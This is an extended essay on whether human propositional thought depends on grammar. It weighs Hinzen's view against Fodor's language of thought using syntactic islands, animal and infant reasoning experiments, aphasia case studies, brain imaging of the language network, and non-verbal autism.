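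One way to choose between these explanations is to look for quirks of grammar that have no obvious purpose in thought. If language only fits thought, a quirk should limit what people can say but not what they can think. Dupre offers an example on Hinzen's behalf, taken from the philosopher John Collins. We can say *Anton broke the bed* and *the bed broke*. We can also say *Anton made the bed*, but not *the bed made*. Breaking and making both need a cause, so the difference seems to have no reason outside language. Linguists explain it by what the verbs require. *Break* requires only a thing that breaks, while *make* requires both a maker and a thing made, and the bed can't be both.

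According to Dupre, *the bed made* is also unthinkable, because it does not specify whether somebody made the bed or the bed made itself. But people can certainly think that a bed came into existence without thinking about who made it, and they can say so in other words. The example shows that this string of words fails to give hearers a complete thought, which Fodor could accept. He could also say that the concept of making includes a maker. Dupre prefers to attribute the difference to syntax because Italian grammar treats the two classes of verbs differently, but a difference in grammar could itself reflect a difference between concepts.

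### Person and Tense

The 2024 argument relies on particular features of grammar, such as Person (the distinction between *I*, *you* and *she*) and Tense (the distinction between, for example, *is* and *was*), rather than on a general match between grammar and thought. Hinzen and colleagues argue that these features systematically help determine which thought a sentence expresses. As far as anyone knows, the features have no counterparts outside grammar. So the thoughts do not appear to be non-linguistic, and language probably does more than express thoughts that exist independently of it.

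Grammatical person makes this kind of difference for Perry's amnesiac, Lingens, who can know a great deal about Rudolf Lingens and still lack the thoughts he would express with *I*. Tense makes a similar difference. The philosopher Arthur Prior observed in 1959 that people who say "thank goodness that's over" are not giving thanks for the date it ended. They could have known that date beforehand without feeling relief.

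These cases make it plausible that Person and Tense mark real differences between thoughts. Other grammatical features do not. The French word for a table is feminine and the usual German word is masculine, but nobody supposes that this gives French and German speakers different thoughts when they want to sit at one. Tense is also a problem, because Mandarin speakers can think about yesterday even though Mandarin verbs have no tense endings. A defender of Tense's role could answer that Mandarin grammar locates events in time by other means, or that it has a tense that isn't pronounced. But the more languages vary in how they locate events in time, the less clear it is that the thoughts depend on Tense in particular.

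The premise that Person has no counterpart outside grammar is also open to question. An animal that sees a predator approaching can know without pronouns that it should run, because it perceives the predator's position relative to itself. Hinzen could reply that this is only a point of view. Person is a system in which the same woman can be *I*, *you* or *she*, depending on who is talking to whom, and an animal can flee without representing itself as one individual among others. That is a good reason to think that perception lacks Person, but some other non-linguistic system might still have it.

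Hinzen and Schroeder concede that language could, logically, be connected with self-reference only by accident. But there is no independent evidence for Fodor's alternative, a Mentalese symbol for *I* or *now*, because he would posit it on the grounds that sentences contain such words. Independent evidence would have to come from thoughts that people's grammar cannot supply, or from thinkers who have no grammar.

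### The same thought in different languages

A hungry English speaker says *I'm hungry* and a hungry Spanish speaker says *tengo hambre*, literally "I have hunger". They seem to have the same thought. If each of them thought in the language they speak, their thoughts should differ as their sentences do.

Fodor also argued that people could not have learned the language they think in. He took learning to consist of testing hypotheses, such as that speakers of one's language may leave out the subject. A child who forms this hypothesis must already have some language to form it in. If the child had to learn that language too, there would have to be an earlier one, and so on without end. Fodor concluded that the language of thought is innate, unlike English and Spanish.

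Dupre answers both objections by separating the languages that communities share from the inner system that generates structures. If this system is innate and the same in everyone, it can be the language of thought even though English and Spanish can't. Mandarin questions illustrate how much of the variation between languages might lie outside this system. English speakers put the question word first, as in *What did Harry buy?* Mandarin speakers leave it where the object would normally be, as in *Húfēi mǎi-le shénme*, "Hufei bought what". On one analysis, the structure in both languages contains the question word in both positions, but English speakers pronounce the first copy and Mandarin speakers pronounce the second.

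If all grammatical differences were like this, languages would differ only in their words and in how people pronounce the structures. Dupre acknowledges that this analysis of questions is highly controversial and that most linguists still attribute some differences between languages to syntax. He mentions a weaker position, on which small differences in structure leave the thought unchanged. But then something other than structure has to make two different structures the same thought.

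### What sentences leave out

Speakers often mean more than their words specify. In *Linguistic Relativity*, Wolff and Holmes (2010) report an example from the psychologist Steven Pinker, *Kids make nutritious snacks*. The sentence could be about children who cook or children who are food, but anyone who says it knows which they mean. *Thought, language, and the argument from explicitness* uses this observation to argue that the vehicle of a thought, meaning whatever carries the thought in someone's head, has to be explicit. Since natural languages are not explicit, the paper concludes that they cannot be the vehicle of thought, although they may have some other role in thinking.

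Dupre discusses four ways a sentence can leave something open and answers each by distinguishing the spoken words from the structure behind them.

| Spoken sentence | What it leaves open | Dupre's answer |
|---|---|---|
| *The dictator's behaviour was sanctioned by the government* | whether the government approved or punished it | *Sanction* is two words that sound the same |
| *She put the keys in the basket on the floor* | whether the keys or the basket began on the floor or in it | Two structures sound the same |
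| *She loved him, and he her* | what he did | The second verb is present but silent |
| *He stole them from her* | who stole what from whom | Each use of *he* is a separate item with its own reference |

The answers about *sanction* and the keys are convincing, and linguists needed different structures for sentences like the one about the keys long before anyone used those structures to defend this view. Hinzen responds similarly to the objection that *it is raining* does not say where. In *Nothing is Hidden*, he asks what grammar contributes to such cases before looking for unspoken additions. As Dupre summarises his position, the sentence's grammar already makes it mean that it is raining here and now. For a Londoner, this is a different thought from *it is raining in London*, so the name of the city is not missing.

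Vicente and Martínez-Manrique (2005) direct the objection at Peter Carruthers, a philosopher who argues, partly from introspection, that we think in natural language. Many people feel that they think in words. But the sentences people hear in their heads leave as much unspecified as the ones they say aloud. Carruthers could posit complete sentences that people are not conscious of, but then the inner voice would no longer be evidence for his view. Hinzen avoids this difficulty because his arguments do not depend on what thinking feels like.

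The pronoun *he* is harder to explain. Calling each use a separate item allows the thoughts to differ, but doesn't explain why one use is about Bill and another about Bob. Both uses have the same grammar and vocabulary, so the difference must come from the thinker's memory, attention or surroundings. Hinzen can accept this, because his account of reference includes the setting as part of the deictic frame. But it means that grammar alone cannot determine which thought someone has.

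Fodor raised a related objection using a case from Kripke. A man hears about a pianist called Paderewski and a politician called Paderewski, and does not realise that they are the same person, so he can believe that the pianist was musical and the politician was not. Fodor argued that English has only one name here, while Mentalese can have two symbols. Dupre replies that the man has two entries in his mental vocabulary, which happen to sound the same and refer to one person. This solves the problem, but it also makes the inner language look more like Mentalese, with symbols that are private, unambiguous and independent of sound. Dupre's proposal still differs from Fodor's in claiming that the same system builds the sentences people say.

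### Understanding ungrammatical sentences

If thoughts are structures that grammar builds, people should be unable to have thoughts that their grammar cannot build. Dupre objects that people seem to have such thoughts whenever they understand an ungrammatical sentence. For example, *The child seems sleeping* is ungrammatical, but English speakers can understand it.

This example is fairly easy to explain, because a hearer can repair the sentence by building the structure of *the child seems to be sleeping*, and the repaired structure can be the thought. Dupre cites evidence that the more repair a sentence needs, the less acceptable people find it. If hearers always had to repair such sentences to understand them, that would support Hinzen, because with a separate Mentalese we might expect hearers to sometimes understand a faulty sentence without repairing it.

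*Ivan sneezed his tooth across the table* is harder to explain. *Sneeze* does not normally take an object, so nobody says *Ivan sneezed Siobhan*, but here it takes *his tooth*. The same is true of *dance* in *Siobhan danced the night away*. Such sentences may be unusual ways of pronouncing ordinary structures. The first would then have the structure of *Ivan sneezed and thereby caused his tooth to move*. Some languages do mark causing with a separate element. In Japanese, for example, *agaru* means "go up" and *ageru* means "raise", or cause to go up.

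Any such explanation must also predict which sentences speakers still reject. The meaning of *Siobhan danced happily the night away* is as obvious as that of *Siobhan danced the night away*, but English speakers reject it. If hearers can repair the sentence without *happily*, they should be able to repair this one too. Perhaps the repair works on single verbs and not on phrases like *danced happily*, but that restriction would need its own explanation.

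Dupre considers two other replies. The first is that people might understand some ungrammatical sentences through a different kind of thought, perhaps one they share with animals. The second is that grammar might build a structure for such a sentence and mark it as defective, but people could still think it. This could explain why *it seems the child to be sleeping* is clear even though it is ungrammatical. It can't explain how people understand a sentence whose structure grammar can't build at all, and some of the best candidates for such sentences involve syntactic islands.

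### What are syntactic islands?

In *What does Jude think that Clayton saw?*, the question word is the object of *saw*, although it comes at the beginning. The two can be even further apart, as in *What does Peter know that Lilly believes that Jude thinks that Clayton saw?* But English speakers can't ask *What did you make the claim that Jude bought?*, even though it is shorter. In 1967 the linguist John Robert Ross called phrases like *the claim that Jude bought* islands, because words can't move out of them.

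One explanation is that a phrase must move in short steps. In *What did Rahim claim that he read?*, *what* moves first to the front of the smaller clause and then to the front of the whole question. In the ungrammatical *What did Rahim believe the claim that he read?*, *what* would have to leave both the clause and the noun phrase around it in one step. If grammar allows only short steps, building a sentence does not require keeping track of everything already built.

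Another explanation is that these questions are grammatical but overload people's memory. If so, people with better working memory should have less trouble with them. Asoulin's *Why should syntactic islands exist?* describes two 2012 studies in which Jon Sprouse and colleagues tested this prediction. They measured people's working memory and how strongly islands affected their judgments of sentences, and found no evidence of a relation between the two.

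Asoulin asks why people often understand sentences that break the island rules. *The boy whose playing the piano loudly I disliked was a student* is ungrammatical, but it clearly means that I disliked a boy's loud piano playing and that the boy was a student. Asoulin calls this a "perfectly thinkable thought". Like Hinzen, he holds that syntax generates a uniquely human kind of thought, so he infers that syntax must have built this one and that the problem arises only when someone tries to say it.

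He finds support in sentences that become acceptable when the speaker leaves words out. *I forget which Balkan language they want to hire someone who speaks* is bad, while *They want to hire someone who speaks a Balkan language, but I forget which* is fine. Many linguists think that the good sentence contains the rest of the question, unpronounced. If syntax could never move *which* out of an island, it is hard to see how leaving the island unpronounced could make the sentence acceptable. But if the problem is in pronunciation, it should disappear when the island isn't pronounced.

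To explain what goes wrong in pronunciation, Asoulin adapts a proposal by Danny Fox and David Pesetsky. Grammar sends a sentence to the speech system in pieces, and the speech system records the order of the words in each piece. It can add to this record later but can't change it. Suppose that it has recorded the order X, Y, Z, and that W then joins the structure in front of them:

| Item that moves to the front | Order already recorded | Order added | Result |
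|---|---|---|---|
| X | X before Y, Y before Z | X before W, W before Y | People can say *X W Y Z* |
| Y | X before Y, Y before Z | Y before W, W before X | No order satisfies every instruction |

If Y moves, Y must come before W, W before X, and X before Y, which is impossible. Fox and Pesetsky use this contradiction to explain why Y cannot move. Asoulin allows Y to move in syntax, where elements have no order, so the thought is available even though nobody can pronounce the structure properly.

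Dupre and Asoulin disagree about whether people can understand sentences that violate islands. Asoulin says that people easily understand countless violations of every kind of island. Dupre finds the question about Rahim and the claim typically uninterpretable, and he counts this as support for identifying language with thought. If language is thought, a sentence without a grammatical structure expresses no thought. But he also gives an example that this explanation doesn't fit, *This is the department which employs a teacher who speaks every language*. The sentence can mean that one teacher in the department speaks every language. Dupre can also read it as saying that, for each language, the department has some teacher who speaks it, and an informal poll supported him. On the standard theory, this second reading requires *every language* to move silently out of the clause beginning with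 *who*, which is an island.

People might understand the second reading through some non-linguistic kind of thought, but that is unlikely, because pictures and maps are bad at representing the meanings of words like *every*. Asoulin's account seems to do better because it allows the movement, but it then has the opposite problem of allowing readings that sentences don't have. *It was a man who told me that every philosopher loves Frege* can't mean that a possibly different man told me about each philosopher. If *every philosopher* moved to produce that reading, it would move silently, so a restriction on pronunciation should not prevent it, and something else must limit what these sentences mean.

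Asoulin's inference from understanding to syntax also has a gap. A hearer who understands the sentence about the boy and the piano might build the structure of a grammatical paraphrase, as in Dupre's account of repair. Fodor could say that the hearer has the thought in Mentalese and recognises a clumsy attempt to express it. Asoulin rules this out by assuming that syntax generates the thought, so his account of islands can't be independent evidence for that assumption. His account would also weaken the argument from *the bed made*, because if syntax can build many structures that people can't acceptably say, an unacceptable sentence is weak evidence about the limits of thought.

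### Thinking without grammar

Animals and infants could provide the independent evidence that Fodor needs. De Cruz (2009) summarises research in which they form high-level categories, infer other individuals' intentions and do rudimentary arithmetic. This does not refute Hinzen, who accepts that animals think. Dupre leaves the question open for the same reason, since animals plainly have mental states but it is controversial whether they have beliefs with propositional content that they can use in all kinds of reasoning.

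Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that animal thought is systematic too. It would be strange to find a monkey that could represent one monkey chasing another but never the reverse. If a creature without grammar has thoughts whose parts recombine, something other than grammar organises them, which seems to contradict Hinzen's premise that nobody knows of any such thing.

Hinzen's best reply is that the organisation he means requires more than recombination. A map on which the church is north of the pub can be redrawn with the pub north of the church, but we do not usually think of maps as containing subjects and predicates. Animals' abilities may also be systematic only within limited domains, such as relations between members of their group. People can combine almost any noun with almost any verb, as in "the table envies the moon". Salje (2019), in *Talking Our Way To Systematicity*, calls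 such recombination unconstrained, and points out that inferring unconstrained thought from unconstrained language requires a further principle connecting the two. Being able to form a sentence about an envious table does not by itself show that there is a matching thought.

In *The best game in town* (2023), Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum make a broader case for language-like thought. They list six features of such thought: separate parts, roles that different parts can fill, predicates that apply to subjects, logical operators such as *not*, usefulness in many kinds of inference, and abstract content. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates separate parts by comparing the phrase *a red dog* with a picture of one. We can delete the word *red* and keep *dog*, but the part of the picture that shows the colour also shows the dog. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues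 argue that the six features tend to occur together in infants and animals as well as in adults.

Carey (2023), in *Do nonlinguistic creatures deploy mental symbols for logical connectives in reasoning?*, accepts that some non-linguistic thought has some features of a language of thought, but denies that there is good evidence that it has logical operators. Her test case is the disjunctive syllogism, the inference from "A or B" and "not A" to "B". This matters for Hinzen because *or* and *not* apply to things that can be true or false, so an animal with mental symbols for them would apparently have propositional thought without grammar.

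In the usual experiment, a researcher hides a reward in one of two cups and shows that the other is empty. Many animals then choose the cup with the reward. They may have reasoned that the reward must be there, but they would also succeed by avoiding the empty cup. Shilpa Mody and Carey designed a harder version for *The emergence of reasoning by the disjunctive syllogism in early childhood* (2016). They used two pairs of cups, A and B, and C and D. The experimenter hid one sticker in each pair without letting the child see which cup it went into. She then showed the child that A was empty and let the child choose a cup.

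A child who only avoids the empty cup has no reason to prefer any of the other three, but a child who reasons "A or B, not A, so B" will choose B. Cup B certainly contains a sticker, while C and D each have an even chance. Mody and Carey found evidence of this reasoning in children aged three to five but not in children aged two and a half. Children of 23 months had succeeded with two cups in a separate experiment, so success on that easier task does not show that a child can make the inference.

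The harder task has limits too. Younger children might fail because they lose track of two stickers and four cups. A child could also succeed without any symbol for *or*, by roughly tracking how likely each cup is to contain a sticker. Each cup starts at one half. When A turns out to be empty, B rises to certainty and the other two stay at one half.

Studies of animals have not settled the matter. Stephen Ferrigno and colleagues concluded in *Reasoning through the disjunctive syllogism in monkeys* (2021) that monkeys can make the whole inference. Jan Engelmann and colleagues gave 16 chimpanzees similar tasks for *Do chimpanzees reason logically?* (2022) and called their results ambiguous. The chimpanzees did well with two cups, and with four cups they chose the logically correct one more often than in a control condition. But in a task with three cups, where one reward was in a single cup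 and another was in one of a pair, they did not reliably choose the single cup, the only one certain to hold a reward.

The best evidence from infants comes from *Precursors of logical reasoning in preverbal human infants* (2018), by Nicoló Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues. They showed infants of 12 and 19 months two objects with identical tops. A cup scooped up one of them, leaving only its top visible. When the other object came into view, an infant could work out which one was in the cup. Infants looked longer when the cup turned out to contain the wrong object, and their pupils widened at the moment they could have made the inference. Carey cites all of these studies and still concludes that animals and prelinguistic children probably do not make logical inferences. An infant who had only kept track of the two objects could be surprised by the wrong one without using anything that means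 *or*.

If Carey is right, Fodor loses one of the most promising sources of evidence for propositional thought without grammar. But that would not show that grammar produces such thought. Children of two and a half already speak in short sentences, and many say *no* long before that, but they did not pass the four-cup test. Either the task was too demanding in other ways, or some grammar is not enough for this kind of reasoning. Fodor could add that an innate Mentalese might mature slowly, with its logical symbols becoming usable at about age three.

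## Can adults reason after losing language?

Children's grammar develops at the same time as their memory and attention, so it is hard to tell which of these a child needs to reason. Adults with aphasia, a loss of language that usually follows a stroke, provide a clearer test. Some of them can no longer understand a simple sentence. If people need grammar to think in propositions, these adults should have lost that ability too.

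Fedorenko and colleagues argue that they have not. Their 2024 article combines studies of aphasia with brain imaging, which can show whether healthy people use their language areas when they reason. Whether this evidence refutes Hinzen depends on which version of his claim we test:

| Version of the claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| People do all their reasoning in language | An adult who reasons well but can't use or understand sentences |
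| Adults use the grammar of their language whenever they think in propositions | An adult who has lost this grammar and still thinks in propositions |
| Thinking in propositions takes the same structure-building operation as grammar, perhaps in another part of the brain | Someone who has lost this operation altogether and still thinks in propositions |
| Children need grammar to become able to think in propositions, but adults may no longer need it | Someone who never had grammar and thinks in propositions |

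The most natural reading of Hinzen's work is that adults use grammar whenever they think in propositions, though he does not believe that all reasoning is in language. He could instead defend the weaker versions of the claim, about a shared operation and about childhood.

### Finding the language network

The language network is a set of connected areas, mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes. Its exact position varies, so researchers locate it in each person with a task called a localizer. The person reads sentences and strings of invented words such as "blunker" in a functional MRI (fMRI) scanner, which measures changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of brain activity. The network consists of the areas that respond more to the sentences. Researchers can then measure how these areas respond to other tasks, such as arithmetic.

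The brain's language network responds most to sentences, less to lists of unconnected words and least to invented words. It responds to speech, writing and signing, and is active both when people produce language and when they understand it. Fedorenko and colleagues distinguish it from Broca's area and Wernicke's area, the two traditional textbook language regions. On their account, Broca's area plans speech movements and Wernicke's area perceives speech sounds, so damage to either could affect speech without destroying language.

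They report that the language network barely responds while people do arithmetic, solve logic problems, read computer code or think about what someone else believes. Many difficult tasks instead engage the multiple demand network, which covers frontal and parietal areas on both sides of the brain, and thinking about other minds engages a separate network.

*The language network as a natural kind* (Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev, 2024) concludes that these language areas form a real unit of the brain and not just a convenient grouping. *Language is widely distributed throughout the brain* (Drijvers, Small and Skipper, 2025) replies that the method is circular, because researchers define the network by its response to language and then find that it is specialised for language. It adds that the network appears only when researchers average over many linguistic processes, and that these processes,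 studied one at a time, involve the whole brain. Drijvers and colleagues doubt that the network would still understand text if it were cut out and kept alive in a vat.

The arithmetic results do not seem circular, because an area that responds more to sentences than to invented words could also have responded to sums. But the localizer can miss areas that grammar depends on, since it leaves out any area that responds equally to sentences and invented words. Low activity in the language network during arithmetic shows that people can do sums without relying much on the areas that respond more to sentences. It is weaker evidence that they can do sums without anything that grammar uses.

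### Arithmetic after severe aphasia

A patient who fails at grammar but succeeds at arithmetic might only show that arithmetic is easier. Researchers therefore look for a double dissociation, in which one patient loses grammar but keeps arithmetic and another shows the opposite pattern, because a difference in difficulty can't explain both cases. Baldo and Dronkers (2006) cite patients of each kind, although they also note studies in which the two deficits often occur together.

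Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005), in *Agrammatic but numerate*, tested three men with extensive damage to the left side of the brain. The men still understood many single words. For example, each of them matched at least 60 of 66 spoken words to the right picture. To test their grammar, the researchers used reversible sentences such as *The man killed the lion*, where knowing the words does not reveal who killed whom. They compared this with sums in which order or grouping matters:

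| Test | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching spoken reversible sentences to pictures (guessing gives 50) | 49/100 | 32/100 | 38/100 |
| Judging whether written sentences are grammatical (guessing gives 20) | 26/40 | 35/40 | 21/40 |
| Subtractions such as 59 − 13 and 13 − 59 | 40/40 | 35/40 | 37/40 |
| Divisions such as 60 ÷ 12 and 12 ÷ 60 | 37/40 | 34/40 | 38/40 |
| Sums with brackets | 45/64 | 52/64 | 43/64 |

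The three men could tell 59 − 13 from 13 − 59, but they could not tell a sentence about a man killing a lion from one about a lion killing a man. In sums with brackets, they made only seven errors between them from ignoring the brackets and working from left to right, which would give 24 instead of 6 for 36 ÷ (3 × 2). Their results on these sums are therefore more impressive than they first look.

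The patients could also apply a rule repeatedly to its own results. The researchers asked them for a number between two whole numbers, then for a bigger one still below the upper limit, and so on. S.O. wrote 2.9, 2.99 and 2.995 and kept going, although he couldn't form a phrase in speech or writing.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that people solve sums by translating them into sentences. They also create a problem for Hinzen, because an equation is true or false, and he says that truth comes from grammar. Varley and colleagues offer two explanations. Arithmetic and language may each have their own structure-building system, or they may share one that the men could still use with numerals but no longer with words. The second explanation fits Chomsky's view that one recursive operation underlies both grammar and arithmetic. It would preserve the version of Hinzen's claim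 in which thought and grammar share an operation, and it would also mean that the men had not lost everything that matters about grammar.

### Beliefs and rules

Thinking about beliefs is closer to Hinzen's subject than arithmetic is. In a typical false-belief test, a man puts his keys in a drawer and someone moves them while he is out. To predict where he will look, people have to consider his false belief about where the keys are. English speakers would describe that belief with an embedded clause, as in *he thinks that the keys are in the drawer*.

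Apperly, Samson and colleagues (2006), in *Intact first- and second-order false belief reasoning*, describe a patient, PH, who had severe difficulty with grammar, including embedded clauses. PH was almost perfect on false-belief tests and could also reason about what one person thinks another person thinks. Varley and Michael Siegal had already reported both false-belief and causal reasoning in a patient with severe loss of grammar.

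If PH represented false beliefs as propositions and had really lost the grammar of embedded clauses, then adults do not need that grammar to think about beliefs. This possibility is the most direct challenge to Hinzen from studies of aphasia. He could reply that PH passed the simpler tests by remembering what each person had last seen. That explanation is less convincing for the tests of beliefs about beliefs, where PH would have had to track what one person had seen another person see.

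Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, looked at inference itself, in both healthy people and people with aphasia. In one task, participants had to find the rule that turned one list of numbers into another, for instance 5, 7 into 7, 5, 7. Another task used syllogisms. From "if the block is large, it is not yellow" and "the block is large", it is easy to infer that the block is not yellow. It is harder to infer from the same rule that a yellow block is not large. A third task used visual patterns. The researchers scanned 29 people, of whom 17 to 23 did each reasoning task, and compared a demanding condition with an easier one:

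| Comparison | Difference in the language network's response | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Reading sentences rather than invented words | 1.55 | below 0.0001 |
| Finding a rule rather than applying it | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| Hard rather than easy syllogisms | −0.04 | 0.71 |
| Hard rather than easy patterns | 0.15 | 0.12 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the conditions had the same effect. Finding a rule therefore produced a small but reliable response in the language network. The harder syllogisms produced a detectable increase in a separate set of frontal and parietal areas, but not in the language network.

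This suggests that the extra work of a harder inference happens outside the language network. It is weaker evidence about whether the propositions themselves are linguistic. Participants had to represent the proposition that the block is not yellow in both the easy and the hard syllogisms, so comparing the two cancels out any activity involved in representing it. The network was strongly active during both, about as much as when people read ordinary sentences of similar length. Reading is enough to explain this activity, but Hinzen would also expect it.

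The two patients avoid this problem because they could not rely on the language network in the same way. They were S.A., aged 78, whom Varley had tested on arithmetic about twenty years earlier, and G.S., aged 50. Neither could reliably work out who did what in *The diver splashed the dolphin*.

S.A. and G.S. scored 25 and 26 out of 30 on a standard test of visual patterns, well above the average for their ages. S.A. also found 19 of 25 number rules and G.S. found 39 of 40, and neither differed significantly from healthy people of their age. To find a rule, S.A. and G.S. had to propose one, check it against a new list and give it up if it failed, which looks very much like treating the rule as true or false. The results refute the view that all reasoning is in language, and they make it less likely that adults need to form sentences to think in propositions.

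The evidence would be even stronger if the men had done the syllogisms, but those were written in sentences they could not understand. The pattern test requires some deduction, but people also have to guess the rule. Kean and colleagues therefore want further studies to use purely deductive tasks without words.

Adams (2020), in *Global aphasia and the language of thought*, argues that research on severe aphasia supports Fodor. The research is evidence against the view that people think in English, but it does not show that they think in mental sentences. Kean and colleagues mention alternatives, such as mental models that work more like diagrams. They favour a language of thought that handles probabilities, although they did not design their experiments to choose between these formats.

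### Reasoning in pictures

By contrast, an imaging study of people who grew up using Japanese Sign Language suggests that reasoning may draw on language. Hino, Umejima and colleagues (2025), in *Neural basis of linguistic factors involved in thought*, scanned 18 signers, 12 of them deaf, while they solved picture-only puzzles. The signers chose either the missing scene in a three-part story or the missing piece of a single picture. The story puzzles produced more activity than the single-picture puzzles in several brain areas, including left frontal and temporal areas associated with language. Some of the same areas were active when the participants watched stories in sign language.

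Hino and colleagues conclude that reasoning and language share three systems, one each for recursion, propositions and whole clauses. But they decided in advance which of these each puzzle required. For example, they assumed that analogies between objects require propositions and that completing a picture does not. A story also contains people, actions and intentions, so the additional activity could have come from thinking about these. The participants may also have described the stories to themselves in sign. The researchers say that the picture-completion puzzles controlled for this, but a sequence of events seems more likely to prompt a description than a missing piece does.

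The researchers also did not locate the language network in each person. They aligned the 18 brains to a standard brain and analysed them as a group, which can make neighbouring areas with different functions look like one. Even if the overlap is real, an area can be active during a task that people could do without it. To show that the language areas are necessary for understanding picture stories, researchers would need to find that people with damage to those areas fail the story puzzles.

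In *A right frontal network for analogical and deductive reasoning*, Mole, Ruffle and colleagues (2025) recruited 247 patients with damage on one side of the brain and 81 healthy people. In one test, participants had to find analogies between sets of coloured numbers. In the other, they answered deductive questions such as this: if Lucy is braver than Samantha, and Samantha is braver than Rebecca, is Lucy braver than Rebecca? In some questions, the premises did not determine the answer.

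Patients with damage to the right frontal lobe did worse on the analogies than those with damage to the left. They also did worse on the deductive questions with no definite answer, but not on the other deductive questions. The researchers used the pattern of damage to identify a right frontal network that matters for both tests and for a widely used test of problem solving.

Since most people's language network is on the left, these results suggest that reasoning depends on something besides language. Hinzen can accept this, because people also need attention and memory to reason. The difference between the two sides appeared in only 6 of the 24 deductive questions, so the study does not show that the left side is unimportant for deduction.

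Researchers can also test this by temporarily interfering with healthy brains. In *Dissociating Language and Thought in Human Reasoning*, Coetzee and colleagues (2023) used magnetic stimulation to inhibit part of Broca's area. People then did worse on a linguistic task but not on a deductive one. Inhibiting an area associated with logic seemed to impair deduction instead, but that decline was not statistically significant. The study is therefore good evidence that language can be impaired without impairing deduction, but only suggestive evidence of the reverse.

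The two sides may also be describing different stages of the same process. *Seeing inferences* reviews imaging research in which left frontal areas in or near Broca's area are active while people take in the premises of a verbal argument, and different areas are active when they draw the conclusion. Perhaps people use language to understand the premises and something else to reason from them. But the version of Hinzen's claim about adults would still require grammar to organise the propositions they reason with.

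### Does aphasia destroy grammar?

All the evidence from patients depends on the assumption that people with severe aphasia have lost their grammar, which Hinzen questions. Many people with aphasia speak in short fragments and leave out small grammatical words, a pattern clinicians call agrammatism. One patient quoted in *Agrammatism and Paragrammatism* explained why he was in hospital by saying "Wednesday", "Paul and dad" and "doctors, two". A person might speak this way because they have lost their grammar or because using it has become very hard.

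Zhang and Hinzen (2022), in *Grammar in 'agrammatical' aphasia*, analysed the speech of 20 English speakers with agrammatism and 20 healthy people. They reasoned that if grammar had broken down, its higher layers should be missing. In *She may be making coffee*, for example, *may* belongs to a higher layer than the ending of *making*. The two groups used words like *may* at similar rates. About 90% of the patients' errors were omissions and about 1% were mistakes in word order. Their speech looks more like a telegram than random combinations of words.

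The patients used fewer past tenses than healthy speakers and embedded clauses without quotation about a quarter as often. But they quoted people more. Describing a picture of a mother and child, they tended to say "You have to take the umbrella!" where healthy speakers would say that the mother was telling the child to take it. Zhang and Hinzen count this as another kind of embedding, which seems generous, since people can act out both sides of a conversation without putting one clause inside another.

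Other evidence suggests that fragmentary speech is a poor guide to lost grammar. In a study of 53 stroke patients, *Grammatical parallelism in aphasia revisited* (2021) found no reliable connection between agrammatic speech and difficulty understanding syntax. But S.A. and G.S. had trouble understanding grammar as well as producing it. Zhang and Hinzen included only people with mild to moderate aphasia who could combine at least three words, and they say their results do not cover all aphasia.

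One of Varley's patients, S.O., recognised grammatical sentences 35 times out of 40, although he couldn't use grammar to understand who did what. Knowledge of grammar can apparently survive when people can't use it for comprehension. But the other two patients, S.A. and P.R., did not score reliably above chance on the same test, so S.O.'s result can't explain why all three men could calculate.

Defenders of Hinzen could say that S.A.'s grammar was intact but inaccessible. The more failures this explanation has to cover, the harder it becomes to say what losing grammar would look like. The explanation is also awkward for Hinzen, because a grammar that S.A. could think with but not use to understand or produce a sentence would be much more like Fodor's separate language of thought.

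Watumull's argument has a similar problem. He argues from aesthetic philosophy and minimalist theory that language, like art, has no purpose, and that it creates thoughts, including proofs. But S.A. found rules he had not seen before, so either language did not create those thoughts, or it survived in a form that ordinary language tests do not detect.

Hinzen and Wiltschko (2022), in *Modelling non-specific linguistic variation in cognitive disorders*, raise a different objection. Most group studies of aphasia find that other mental abilities have declined too, so a few remarkable individuals may be misleading. Kean and colleagues reply that strokes often damage neighbouring areas with different functions, which would produce this association even if thought did not depend on language. Their reply is convincing on whether language is necessary for reasoning, because one person who reasons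 normally without language is enough to show that it is not, however many others lose both. But this argument depends on how completely that person has lost language.

### What a mind may keep from language

S.A. became ill at 45, after decades of using language, and he may have kept abilities that he could not have developed without it. Varley and colleagues allow that grammar might give children a template for learning mathematics that they no longer need as adults. Their patients calculated with written numerals, a notation that people normally learn through teaching and conversation. Kean and colleagues say that their experiments do not address whether children need language to learn to reason.

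No study of adults who lose language can refute this version of Hinzen's claim, but it is much weaker than the idea that grammar and propositional thought are one system. If grammar helps to build an ability that later works without it, the two are separate in adults, even if nobody could have had one without the other.

Fedorenko and colleagues doubt the developmental claim too. They point out that some deaf children who have little access to language for years can still learn mathematics and reason about causes, although some kinds of reasoning develop late. They also cite imaging studies in which the language network is already separate from reasoning areas by about age four. But most children that age have been speaking in sentences for a year or more, so we can't tell from these studies whether grammar helped them reason at two or three.

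## What happens to thought when language fails to develop or becomes disordered?

Adults who lose language may keep abilities they gained from it as children, so Hinzen considers people who never acquired language a better test of whether human thought needs grammar. He has worked mainly with autistic people who have almost no language. He has also studied schizophrenia, in which people usually speak in sentences but may say things that are impossible to follow or believe.

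If propositional thought were independent of language, a child who never acquired language could still have it. The child could think that the keys are in the drawer, or that Dad wrongly believes they are, and would have trouble only expressing the thought. We would expect at least some of these children to do well on nonverbal tests of such thoughts. If grammar organises this kind of thought, none of them should do well on these tests, even if they are good at puzzles.

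### Autistic people with almost no language

*Mind–Language = ?* (Hinzen, Slušná and colleagues, 2020) reports that 25–30% of people on the autism spectrum are non- or minimally verbal. It argues that the non-verbal human mind is a fundamentally different type of mind, not an ordinary one that lacks a means of expression. On this view, language is part of ordinary human cognition, so when it doesn't develop, the rest of cognition develops differently too.

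"Non-verbal" here means more than "not speaking". Some people who can't speak can write or sign, so they have language. In some genetic conditions, such as Angelman syndrome, children who don't speak often understand much more than they can say. But Hinzen and Wiltschko report that non-verbal autistic people generally understand no more language than they produce.

They also report that these children communicate in their own ways and may learn a few words to get what they want. The children don't point or use words simply to show somebody something interesting. This fits Hinzen's view that such pointing is an early sign of grammar. But reduced pointing is characteristic of autism, including in children who learn to talk, so it may have another cause.

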